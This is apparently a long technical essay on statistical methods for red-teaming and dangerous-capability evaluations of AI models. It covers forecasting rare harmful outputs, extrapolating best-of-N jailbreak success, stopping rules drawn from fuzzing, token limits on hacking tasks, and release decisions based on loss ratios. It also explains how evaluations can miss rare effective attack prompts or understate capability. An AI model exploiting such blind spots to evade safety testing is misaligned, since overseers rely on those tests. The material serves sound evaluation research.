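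They also used the forecasts to divide a fixed compute budget between two models that write red-teaming prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote better prompts but cost 10 to 100 times as much as Claude 3.5 Haiku. After seeing 100 to 1,000 prompts from each model, they forecast which one would produce the single most effective prompt with the remaining budget. This is a fixed-budget search with two arms, where the best arm is the one with the highest maximum rather than the highest average.

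The forecast chose correctly in 63% of 223 settings. Always choosing the model that won more often would have been right in 54%, so forecasting added about 20 correct choices. When the two models' best prompts differed by more than a factor of 100, accuracy rose to 79%. The forecasts are therefore more useful for avoiding large mistakes than for close comparisons.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed piece of text, which takes a single pass through the model, even when the probability is tiny. A hacking task has no fixed text, so the evaluator would have to run it many times per prompt. Jones and colleagues tried repeated sampling on a smaller scale, with at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million in total. That is affordable for short answers but not for agents that work for hours. They suggest saving money by dropping prompts early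 if they are unlikely to have the highest probabilities.

### When the forecast breaks

Jones and colleagues assume that prompts before and after release come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt to the model. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) identify two conditions for an accurate forecast. The tail of the scores must stay straight out to the size of the deployment, and the test set must include the kinds of prompt that will cause the worst failures.

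A rare but effective kind of prompt breaks the second condition even if the distribution never changes. In one of their experiments, a language model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were especially effective. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast can be far too low.

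The problem also occurs with real user prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum scored such prompts, all marked as toxic, by the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

The error grows when deployment prompts differ in kind from test prompts. When they drew the password test set only from the mildest kind of prompt and the deployment prompts from the other kinds, the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also prove that two distributions of prompts can be almost identical by standard measures and still have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart in a large enough deployment. Showing that test prompts resemble real ones on average therefore doesn't establish that their worst cases will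 be similar.

Ordinary sampling noise tends to make the forecast too high. Schwarzer and Niekum advise against relying on this bias as a safety margin, because its size depends on the shape of the tail and the number of prompts.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also combines estimates for individual prompts with extreme value theory. Its experiment used 309 harmful requests with 25 paraphrases each, split at random into a test set (30%) and a deployment set (70%). Splitting the paraphrases at random would leave almost every request in the test set, so success in this experiment supports forecasts for new wordings of known requests, but not for new kinds of request.

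### Predicting many attempts from a few

An attacker can also try the same request repeatedly. If a model succeeds at every task 1% of the time, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success on each task. But if the average is 1% because a few tasks are easy and most are nearly impossible, the model will solve far fewer tasks. With one such mixture (a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9), it solves about 22% of tasks with 100 attempts per task, and about 37% with 1,000.

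Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this idea in a method called SABER. They make *n* attempts at each request, fit a beta distribution to the success rates and extrapolate to a larger number of attempts, *N*. If *S*ₙ is the share of requests that succeeded at least once in *n* attempts, the forecast is

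*S*_N ≈ 1 − (1 − *S*ₙ)(*n*/*N*)^α.

The parameter α comes from the fitted distribution and describes how many requests have rates close to zero. For example, if 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or about 80%.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, using three attack methods, two target models and two automated judges. SABER used 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. The baseline, which took each request's observed success rate as exact, had an average error of 12.0 points. This baseline assumes that a request that failed 100 times will never succeed, although many such requests succeed later.

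The number of attempts can also change which attack looks more dangerous. In one comparison, a method that was less successful than another on a single attempt had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A ranking based on one attempt per request would have misled the evaluator about an attacker who keeps trying.

SABER assumes that attempts are independent and can run in parallel, so an attacker who learns from earlier attempts could do better than the forecast. Feng and colleagues point out that the fitted curve also applies only to the chosen requests, attack method, model and judge. Adding requests of a new kind can change α, which changes every forecast.

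The beta distribution also has problems with rare capabilities. Whenever α is above zero, the formula predicts that every request will eventually succeed, even if the model cannot do some of them. If no request succeeds during testing, the best-fitting distribution puts every success rate at zero, so the forecast is zero for any number of attempts. SABER is useful once an evaluation has produced some successes, but it can't replace the upper bound from a run with none.

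### When to stop looking for bugs

Software testers have studied adaptive searches for longer. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any triggers an error. *STADS* (2018) treats fuzzing like a biologist's search for new species. Each part of the program that an input can reach is a species, and the tester wants to know how many remain unseen.

The classic tool is the Good–Turing estimator, which divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of samples. If 10,000 inputs have reached each of five parts of the program exactly once, the estimate is about 0.0005 new parts from the next input. Lee and Böhme (2025) explain in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* that the chance of finding a new error can't be higher than the chance of finding anything new, so a tester could stop once the estimate is low enough.

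This works when the inputs are independent. But a modern "greybox" fuzzer saves the inputs that reach new code and makes variations of them, so its chance of finding a particular error rises during the search. Estimators designed for independent inputs then substantially understate the remaining risk, a problem that Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks acceptable might have needed to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach that level of risk.

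They proposed new estimators to correct this, but accurate correction has proved difficult. Lee and Böhme tested three estimators designed for adaptive fuzzing on eight programs, running 20 campaigns of 24 hours on each. One underestimated the chance of a new discovery by a factor of about 2,600 on average. The other two overestimated it by average factors of about 70 and 33. Overestimates waste testing time, but an underestimate of that size could lead testers to stop a search that was still finding new things.

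Related discoveries cause another error. When one input reaches a thousand new parts of a program, the Good–Turing estimate jumps as if there had been a thousand separate discoveries. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that contain something seen only once. In non-adaptive fuzzing of seven programs, their method stopped 17% too late in the median case, compared with 127% for Good–Turing. Red-teamers could likewise count a breakthrough that leads to twenty similar failures as one discovery.

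*STADS* found that adaptive bias was largest early in a campaign and shrank as discoveries slowed, which suggests waiting for a quiet period before trusting an estimate. A recent proposal is to wait until the number of species seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, set out a plan to test this rule on real programs and on artificial ones where the right answer is known. They warn that the bias might level off or grow again. In red-teaming, a new idea after a quiet week could make it grow again.

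### Which stopping guarantees survive

Choosing test items based on earlier results does little harm when the evaluator controls each item's chance of selection. Hsu and Shekhar prove that their betting test for a model's average score on a fixed pool of questions stays valid under such adaptation, as long as every question keeps some chance of selection. The evaluator knows those chances and can correct for them. A red-teamer who invents prompts has no such probabilities and so can't estimate an average rate from the results.

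Results from adaptive red-teaming can still justify an alarm. Zhou and colleagues test the claim that a system has no failure mode, meaning no sufficiently common category of input on which it performs below a set standard. For a dangerous capability, the corresponding claim might be that no category of prompt succeeds more than 1% of the time. If that is true, no choice of category gives the evaluator a bet with a positive expected profit. The evaluator can therefore choose categories in response to the results and stop at any time, provided that each prompt is drawn at random from the chosen category. For hand-written prompts, the claim has to be that no individual prompt succeeds more than 1% of the time.

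A tester usually needs time to find a weakness, and a single bet placed at the start would lose nearly all its money before then. Zhou and colleagues therefore spread the money over many possible starting points. Suppose the evaluator divides one unit into 100 equal bets, each starting at a different probe and backing a success rate of 50% against the claimed 1%. A success multiplies an active bet by 50, and a failure roughly halves it. If probes 41 and 42 both succeed after 40 failures, the bet that started at probe 41 grows from 0.01 to 25 units, which is above the 20 needed to reject the claim with a 5% error limit. The tester may repeat a successful probe, because the claim covers every probe, not just the average.

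In simulations with an artificial weakness in chemistry questions, an auditor who knew where to look detected the weakness after only about 15 to 25 observations. Zhou and colleagues also audited a system that extracts social information from clinical notes. The adaptive auditor learned to sample most often from the categories where accuracy was low, without knowing those categories in advance.

An evaluator has less flexibility in giving the all-clear than in raising the alarm. Zhou and colleagues prove that, until a preset budget runs out, no anytime-valid test can usefully show that an auditor's strategy has failed, because the strategy might be about to find a weakness using what it has learned. The evaluator must therefore choose the budget in advance and begin collecting evidence for a pass only when it is spent. Adaptive red-teaming thus combines a fixed-confidence rule for raising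 the alarm with a fixed-budget rule for reporting that the search found nothing.

Even then, a pass applies only to that auditor's strategy. In the simulations, weaker strategies often passed systems that had a failure mode. A pass extends to the whole system only in the limit of an unlimited budget, and only if the strategy is certain to converge on a failing category whenever one exists. Random sampling combined with a model that learns where failures occur can meet that condition for a defined population of prompts, but no strategy is known to meet it for prompts that attackers have yet to invent.

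## The compute limit inside each attempt

An evaluator can run many trials and still measure the wrong thing if each attempt is too short. Suppose a hacking task takes at least 30 million tokens to complete, but the evaluator stops every attempt at 2.5 million, so the model always fails. After 299 failures, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%. That is true at 2.5 million tokens, where the success rate is zero, but at 40 million it might be 90%. The 299 short attempts use about 750 million tokens, enough for 18 attempts of 40 million, the first of which would probably have succeeded.

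### Failed or unfinished

When the limit ends an attempt, the evaluator learns only that success would have taken more than 2.5 million tokens, if it had come at all. Statisticians call this a right-censored result. A medical trial that ends while some patients are still alive has the same problem, because nobody yet knows how long they will live.

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) separates attempts at mathematics problems into correct, incorrect and unfinished. In one example, Qwen3-8B, a small model, had to find the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. One attempt reached the right answer after 1,478 tokens, and another reached a wrong answer after 3,032. A third was still testing small primes when it hit the limit of 4,096 tokens. A pass-or-fail score counts both the wrong answer and the unfinished attempt as failures, although the unfinished one might have succeeded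 with more tokens. Jiang and colleagues use all three outcomes to predict how often a model will succeed at other token limits, but only up to the limit in their data.

To judge how much a higher limit could change the result, readers need to know how many attempts ran out of tokens, as well as how many succeeded. Suppose 300 attempts produce no success. If the model stopped before the limit in 240 of them and ran out of tokens in 60, a higher limit could have turned at most 60 attempts, or 20%, into successes. If it ran out of tokens in all 300, the success rate at a higher limit could be anything from zero to 100%.

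This reasoning requires a limit set in advance. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats attempts that reach a preset step limit as censored, but not those that end because the agent produced output the test software couldn't run. An evaluator who cuts off attempts that look hopeless also violates this requirement, because those attempts differ from the ones that continue.

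### Capability as a curve

Let *F*(*c*) be the probability that the model succeeds within *c* tokens. AISI calls this function a capability curve. The success rate *p* at an attempt limit of *c* is one point on the curve. Most evaluations report a single point, which METR (2026) calls the score at fixed expenditure.

One long attempt also gives the result at every lower limit, provided the model doesn't adjust its pace to the limit. If the model finds the hidden file after 12 million tokens of a 50-million-token attempt, it would have failed with a limit of 10 million and succeeded with a limit of 15 million. If it hasn't found the file by 50 million, the attempt doesn't show whether it would have succeeded with more tokens.

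*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts a task as solved from the first correct answer onwards, so its curves can never fall, even if the model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. That is reasonable when the task is to find a hidden file, which an attacker would recognize, but less so for medical advice, where a user may not know which of several answers was best.

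### What happened when AISI raised the limit

McFadyen and colleagues at AISI studied 12 models that OpenAI and Anthropic released between April 2025 and April 2026. They ran six of the models on five public benchmarks and added AISI's earlier results for ten models on short hacking tasks and five models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The models could summarize their earlier work when they ran short of memory, and on the public benchmarks they could submit many answers. The gains in the table are averages across models, in percentage points.

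| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Gain | Models still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medicine) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None of 6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | Some |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Some |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All 6 |
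| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some |
| AISI hacking tasks | 71 | – | 50 million | – | All 10 |
| The Last Ones | 1 | – | 100 million | – | 3 of 5 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the usual limits are already high. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, measures from 1 million tokens instead and reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks by 10 million. On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit.

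The hacking tasks are the closest to a dangerous capability evaluation. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models had only a few attempts at each task, so luck may account for some of these successes. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The Last Ones has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

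AISI also estimates each model's 80% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. Another recent model's horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation because the longest task in the suite, according to an earlier post by UK AISI, takes 12 hours.

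The limit also affects the trend in time horizons. Among models released over the past year, the time horizon rose about 60% more steeply with a limit of 50 million tokens than with one of 2.5 million. On a logarithmic scale, a slope that much steeper would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

There are reasons to keep the limit low. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI used a limit of 2.5 million tokens because it wanted comparable results and because success rates without the limit were too high to calculate a horizon. Even at 2.5 million tokens, two of the newest models solved nearly all of the longest tasks. For those models, the suite needs harder tasks more than a higher limit.

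### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI compared human working time with the fewest tokens that any agent needed to solve each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. The number of tokens grows as a power of human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI illustrates this with thousands of tokens for a minute's work and millions for an hour's, but those round numbers imply faster growth than the fitted law. Under that law, an hour's work should take at most 60 times as many tokens as a minute's.

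*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found a similar minimum on a smaller scale. When a Gemini model solved a planning puzzle, it used about 47 tokens per step of the shortest solution. Its wrong answers clustered near the longest output lengths, which suggests it was running out of tokens.

A uniform limit is therefore generous for short tasks and tight for long ones. The Last Ones took at least 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work, and at that rate 2.5 million tokens cover less than two hours. Tokens aren't the only obstacle, though, because a limit 20 times higher lengthened the models' horizons only six- or sevenfold. If tokens were the only obstacle, the models should have been able to handle tasks at least 20 times as long.

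The power law compares different tasks, so it doesn't show how much a model gains from extra tokens on the same task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* warns against confusing these two relationships. An evaluator can use the law to choose a starting limit for each task, but still needs the capability curve to see whether that limit was high enough.

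### One long attempt or many short ones

An evaluator can also split the same compute into several attempts and count a task as solved if any of them succeeds. With *B* tokens split into *k* independent attempts, the chance of solving the task is

1 − [1 − *F*(*B*/*k*)]^*k*.

Suppose one attempt of 50 million tokens succeeds half the time. Ten attempts of 5 million tokens are more likely to produce at least one success only if each has more than a 6.7% chance of succeeding. If the task needs 30 million tokens, all ten will fail.

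McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt with ten at the same total compute. The success rates below are for the full limit on each benchmark, and the last column gives the total compute at which ten attempts began to do better than one.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Ten do better from about |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
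| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Newer models gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, three of the newest did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

Scoring errors may account for part of the HealthBench gain. An AI judge scored the answers with a typical error of about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an answer needed 0.38 to count as a success. McFadyen and colleagues argue that errors in both directions cancel out, but they don't when one passing score out of ten is enough. If the errors were independent, a model whose answers all deserved 0.2 would still pass at least once in ten attempts about 92% of the time. The judge's errors tended to repeat on the same questions, so the actual inflation is probably smaller than this calculation implies.

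Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, explain why short attempts often can't replace a long one. On a given task, successful attempts use similar numbers of tokens, so the chance of success stays near zero until the token limit reaches that range, then climbs quickly. The curve for a whole benchmark looks smooth because this climb happens at different limits for different tasks.

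Something between the extremes may work best. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that, on a shape-packing problem with 100 million tokens, three sessions beat one long session by 264 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to winning about 82% of the time. Ten short sessions beat the long session by 355 points. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) found that, in competitive programming, repeatedly revising one solution beat generating many separate ones at every budget. Once revision stopped helping, running several revision threads in parallel raised the score further.

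### Cost per success

Irregular prefers to judge whether an attack is affordable by its cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Cost per success is high when the token limit per attempt is low, because few attempts succeed. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again when the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both observed this pattern on difficult tasks, and AISI suggests using the lowest point to choose the limit.

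The limit that minimizes tokens per success can be much too low for testing a model against a danger threshold. AISI describes a model that might succeed 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. If the success rate rises evenly with the logarithm of the limit, and failed attempts always use every token, then tokens per success are lowest at a limit of about 3 million, where the model succeeds 8% of the time. Each success takes about 36 million tokens at that limit and 129 million at the 50-million limit. If the danger threshold were 10%, the evaluator would clear the model at the 3-million limit, even though it succeeds 30% of the time at 50 million.

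An attacker who can retry freely would choose the cheaper attempts, but one who expects to be locked out after the first failure would pay for the 30% chance, which isn't expensive. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, attempts cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, 299 trials of one set-up cost about $3,000, and clearing 50 set-ups costs about $150,000.

### Raising the limit until the curve levels off

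Another approach is to keep raising the limit until more compute stops helping. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets" of this kind, based on whether a model has stopped reaching harder tasks. McFadyen and colleagues use a numerical criterion to describe their curves. If *y*(*c*) is the success rate at limit *c* in percentage points, the rate of growth is

[*y*(*c*) − *y*(*c*/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

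and a curve counts as level if this is below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. In practice, the last doubling must add less than 0.3 points.

To see how this would work as a stopping rule, suppose half the tasks in a suite typically take 2 million tokens and the other half 30 million. With enough tokens, the model succeeds in 90% of attempts at either kind. The number of tokens needed is log-normally distributed across attempts, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in its natural logarithm.

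| Attempt limit (tokens) | 2.5 million | 5 million | 10 million | 20 million | 40 million | 80 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 34.7% | 44.9% | 45.0% | 49.0% | 82.4% | 90.0% |

An evaluator who doubles the token limit until the success rate stops rising will stop at 10 million tokens and report half the eventual success rate. Waiting for two doublings in a row without a rise would avoid the mistake here, but if the harder tasks took 100 million tokens, the evaluator would still stop too early, at 20 million. How long to wait depends on the gap between the easier and harder tasks, which the evaluator doesn't know.

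The rule does even worse with one long task. No attempt completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who began at 2.5 million and counted only complete attacks would see a flat line at zero and stop immediately. Scoring each of the 32 steps would help, because the model can make visible progress well before it completes the attack.

The evaluator should also check why attempts ended. In the imaginary suite, nearly all attempts at the harder tasks are still running when they reach the 10-million-token limit, so the flat curve is not evidence of a ceiling. When McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was correct, 39% of the failed attempts on TerminalBench ran out of tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro only about 1% did, and the rest ended because the model kept repeating the same answer. The flat curves on SWE-Bench Pro are therefore better evidence of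 a real limit, at least for that set-up. But a weak agent may continue without making progress until it exhausts any budget, so the evaluator still needs a token limit and should report the result as undecided if many attempts reach it.

Random variation is another difficulty, as it is for optstop's stabilization rule. With five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks, or 355 in total, one success during the last doubling adds 0.28 percentage points and the curve counts as level, but two successes make it count as rising. To show with 95% confidence that the last doubling adds less than 0.3 points, the evaluator would need at least 994 attempts with no success during that doubling.

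Pauses also occur in real results. In *Early Signals, Strong Decisions* (2026), the accuracy of one method of combining many answers to mathematics problems grew slowly between 200,000 and 400,000 tokens. Spending the same tokens differently largely removed the pause. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 15 hard programming tasks. Choosing the best of several independent answers solved 80.0% of them with 1,000 tokens and 77.8% with 5,000, so the plateau rule would end the test. When the model could instead revise its work in response to feedback, its score rose from 57.8% to 93.3% over the same range and to at least 97.8% by 20,000 tokens.

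A limit high enough for one model may be too low for its successor. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance levelled off in every release period, but the largest useful number of tokens grew over time. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports no plateau for seven models released up to February 2026. McFadyen and colleagues later found that, on The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer Claude Mythos Preview both levelled off within 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 seemed unable to get much further, but Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

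### Predicting long attempts from short ones

Long attempts would be less necessary if evaluators could predict their results from shorter ones. Methods such as SABER predict the effect of making more attempts, not longer ones. Jorgensen and colleagues did test shorter attempts, and could tell successive generations of models apart with 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens. Those runs use at most 20 million tokens, while the full evaluation, with five runs on each of 107 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens per run, could use nearly 27 billion. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, and one of those tasks may test a dangerous capability.

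The early part of a single run is a poor guide to the rest. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested forecasts of how far AI research agents would improve their best score. After seeing 5–20% of a run, no forecaster did better than assuming the score would stay where it was. Scores rose in steps separated by long flat stretches. Comparing several runs of the same task did help show which tasks had the most room for improvement.

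Extrapolating from short tasks to long ones is also risky. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that time-horizon data isn't enough to establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, although several analysts have drawn that conclusion from it. When tasks differ in difficulty, the risk of failure can appear to fall even if it is constant within every task, because the longer tasks that agents complete tend to be low-risk ones. Repeated runs of the same tasks can help distinguish a real fall in risk from differences between tasks. In METR's original data, these runs suggest that the risk doesn't fall for the five frontier models, under assumptions that can't be tested with the data. In the updated data, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times.

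For now, the evaluator has to run some long attempts, but not every attempt needs the highest limit. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) sets time limits by a known random rule that keeps the average cost within a budget, so the choice of limit doesn't depend on how an attempt is going. An evaluator with a billion tokens could similarly give 300 attempts a limit of 2.5 million tokens each and five others, chosen at random, a limit of 50 million each. If none succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1.0% at the lower limit and 45% at the higher one.

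## Which rule suits which deployment decision

A billion tokens can cover 300 short attempts and a handful of long ones, but whether that is enough testing depends on the deployment decision. The 5% error limits in the running example are a convention. An evaluator can instead decide how much evidence a release needs by considering how bad each mistake would be.

### Deriving the evidence from the losses

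Let *L* be the loss ratio, the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of needlessly holding back an acceptable one. Releasing has the lower expected cost when

P(dangerous) × *L* ≤ P(acceptable),

which means that the odds of danger are at most 1/*L*. Testing multiplies the prior odds, *O*₀, by the likelihood ratio of the results, so the results justify release only if

likelihood ratio ≤ 1/(*L* × *O*₀).

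With Kaur's loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds, the likelihood ratio has to fall to 0.01. If the acceptable rate is half the dangerous rate, this takes 915 clean trials when the dangerous rate is 1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. At $10 a trial, 92,097 trials would cost about $920,000 for a single set-up.

In the running example the two rates are further apart, at 1% and 0.1%, so the evaluator needs fewer trials. The table gives the length of the clean run that would justify release.

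| Loss ratio | Prior odds of danger 1 to 9 | Even odds | 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 255 | 498 |
| 100 | 267 | 509 | 752 |
| 1,000 | 521 | 764 | 1,007 |

People will disagree about the loss ratio, partly because different people bear the losses. A delay costs the developer revenue, while most of the harm from a dangerous release would fall on the public. A developer that counts only its own losses might put the ratio at 10 when a regulator would put it at 1,000. Starting from even odds, the regulator would then require about 500 more trials than the developer. Lowering both rates in the example tenfold would multiply every number in the table by about ten, so the two sides have more reason to argue about the danger threshold than about the loss ratio.

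The prior can matter more than either. If *L* × *O*₀ is 1 or less, the rule permits release without testing. A developer with a loss ratio of 10 who puts the probability of danger at 5% meets this condition. For this reason, Kaur's template for reporting clean results includes the loss ratio and the prior odds along with the evidence threshold.

### When more trials are worth their price

The loss rule determines when the evidence is good enough for release, but not whether more evidence is worth collecting. Decision theorists answer that with the value of information, the amount by which new evidence should reduce the expected loss. The evaluator keeps testing as long as this value exceeds the cost.

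The rule fails at the first trial if the evaluator applies it to one trial at a time. With even starting odds and a loss ratio of 100, the evaluator would hold the model back. One clean trial barely changes the odds and one success makes them worse, so neither result would change that decision, and the first trial has no value. The same is true of each of the next several hundred trials, so the evaluator has to compare whole testing plans instead of single trials.

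Suppose that holding back an acceptable model costs $1 million, releasing a dangerous one costs $100 million and each trial costs $10.

| Plan | Dangerous model released | Acceptable model held back | Expected loss, including trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back without testing | 0% | 100% | $500,000 |
| 299 trials, no successes allowed | 5.0% | 26% | $2,609,000 |
| 900 trials, one success allowed | 0.12% | 23% | $182,000 |
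| 2,400 trials, seven successes allowed | 0.004% | 0.3% | $28,000 |

The 299-trial plan is worse than not testing, because a 5% chance of a $100 million mistake has a far higher expected cost than a guaranteed delay. The best fixed plan runs about 2,400 trials, while the loss rule requires only 509 if all are clean. At that point, releasing and holding back have almost the same expected loss, so a plan that stops there gains almost nothing. The additional trials let the evaluator release more of the acceptable models and fewer of the dangerous ones.

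If trials cost more than about $360 each, the evaluator should hold the model back rather than run a fixed plan, because no fixed plan repays its cost. A sequential plan is still worth running at somewhat higher prices because it stops early for the worst models.

Delay can cost more than computing. If the $1 million is the cost of a month's delay, one extra day costs as much as 3,300 trials. An evaluator with enough computers should then run a large fixed batch in parallel, even if a sequential test would use half as many trials.

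### Adding safeguards, or releasing without them

A developer who finds a dangerous capability usually has options between full release and cancellation. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how the company released one underlying model in two forms in June 2026. In Fable 5, the public form, a less capable model answers queries on some sensitive topics. Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions and went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic tuned Fable's safeguards conservatively, so they sometimes catch harmless requests, but they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

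If needless safeguards do a tenth as much harm as a needless delay, the loss ratio for leaving safeguards off rises from 100 to 1,000. The developer should then add them unless the odds that the model is dangerous are below 1 to 1,000. Most models would therefore need safeguards before any testing, and testing would matter mainly when the developer wanted to remove them.

A sequential rule works well for the decision to add safeguards. A model that succeeds half the time will usually reach the alarm boundary after about four trials, and the developer can start work on the safeguards the same day. The evaluator may still want to use the rest of the budget after the decision is made, since more successes show which kinds of request the safeguards have to block.

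Safeguards also reduce the evidence needed for release. If they stop nine in ten attempts at misuse, the loss ratio falls from 100 to 10, and starting from even odds, the required clean run falls from 509 trials to 255. The developer then has to show that the safeguards are that effective, which means estimating another rate against attackers who adapt.

The decision to release a model without safeguards rests entirely on the claim that the model lacks the dangerous capability, so an error target should determine the number of trials. If the developer expects no successes, a fixed-length run with no successes meets the target in the fewest trials, and it is practical because everyone knows the number beforehand. A sequential test is better if the model may succeed occasionally at an acceptable rate. Either way, the evaluator has to repeat the test for every set-up the claim covers.

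### Screening many models

A regulator or a hosting company may have to check a hundred models at once. If past screening suggests that one in ten is dangerous, the evaluator can start from odds of 1 to 9 and require 267 clean trials of each model instead of 509. This prior is easier to defend than a developer's opinion of its own model, as long as the new models resemble those already screened.

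Sequential testing is much more useful when a large share of the models have the dangerous capability. If ten of a hundred models succeed half the time and the others never succeed, stopping early saves at most 10% of the trials, because the other 90 models still need their full runs.

With only 10,000 trials for the whole batch, each model gets 100. That is more than enough to detect a model that succeeds on 10% of trials, which would fail all 100 only about three times in 100,000. A model that succeeds on 1% of trials would fail all 100, and so go undetected, about 37% of the time. A small fixed budget is therefore enough to identify the obviously dangerous models, but not to show that the others are safe.

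### Retesting after a change

Developers often judge an updated model by how much it differs from the previous one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, notes that the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in tests of biological and chemical capabilities, and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the company's threshold for helping to create novel weapons. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards.

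The loss rule shows how much of the old evidence an evaluator can reuse after a model is updated. Suppose 509 clean trials have reduced the odds that the old model is dangerous to 1 to 100, and the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the update has created the capability. The odds that the new model is dangerous are then about 1 to 8, and with a loss ratio of 100, the new model needs 277 clean trials. If the chance is 1%, it needs 78. The evaluator cannot simply continue the old run, because those trials came from a different model.

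A fixed budget suits small, frequent updates because evaluators can set it from the estimated chance of a change and run the same tasks each time. That estimate is the weak point, since several modest changes in a row can add up to a large one. Comparing each new model with the last fully evaluated one is therefore safer than comparing it with its immediate predecessor.

### Testing on a schedule

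Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model what happens when evaluators keep testing while AI systems improve. They measure danger on a single scale, where *y*ₜ is the level of the most dangerous thing a system can do at time *t*. The evaluators' estimate of *y*ₜ is the highest level at which any test has detected a capability, so it can be too low but never too high.

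How far it falls short depends on the test sensitivity, *r*(*y*), which is the rate at which tests detect danger around level *y*. The probability that the evaluators have noticed that a system is past a threshold *y*\* is

1 − exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y*\* to *y*ₜ.

When the system has only just reached the threshold, the integral and the chance of detection are both zero. Detection therefore always comes after the crossing, and higher sensitivity just above the threshold shortens the delay.

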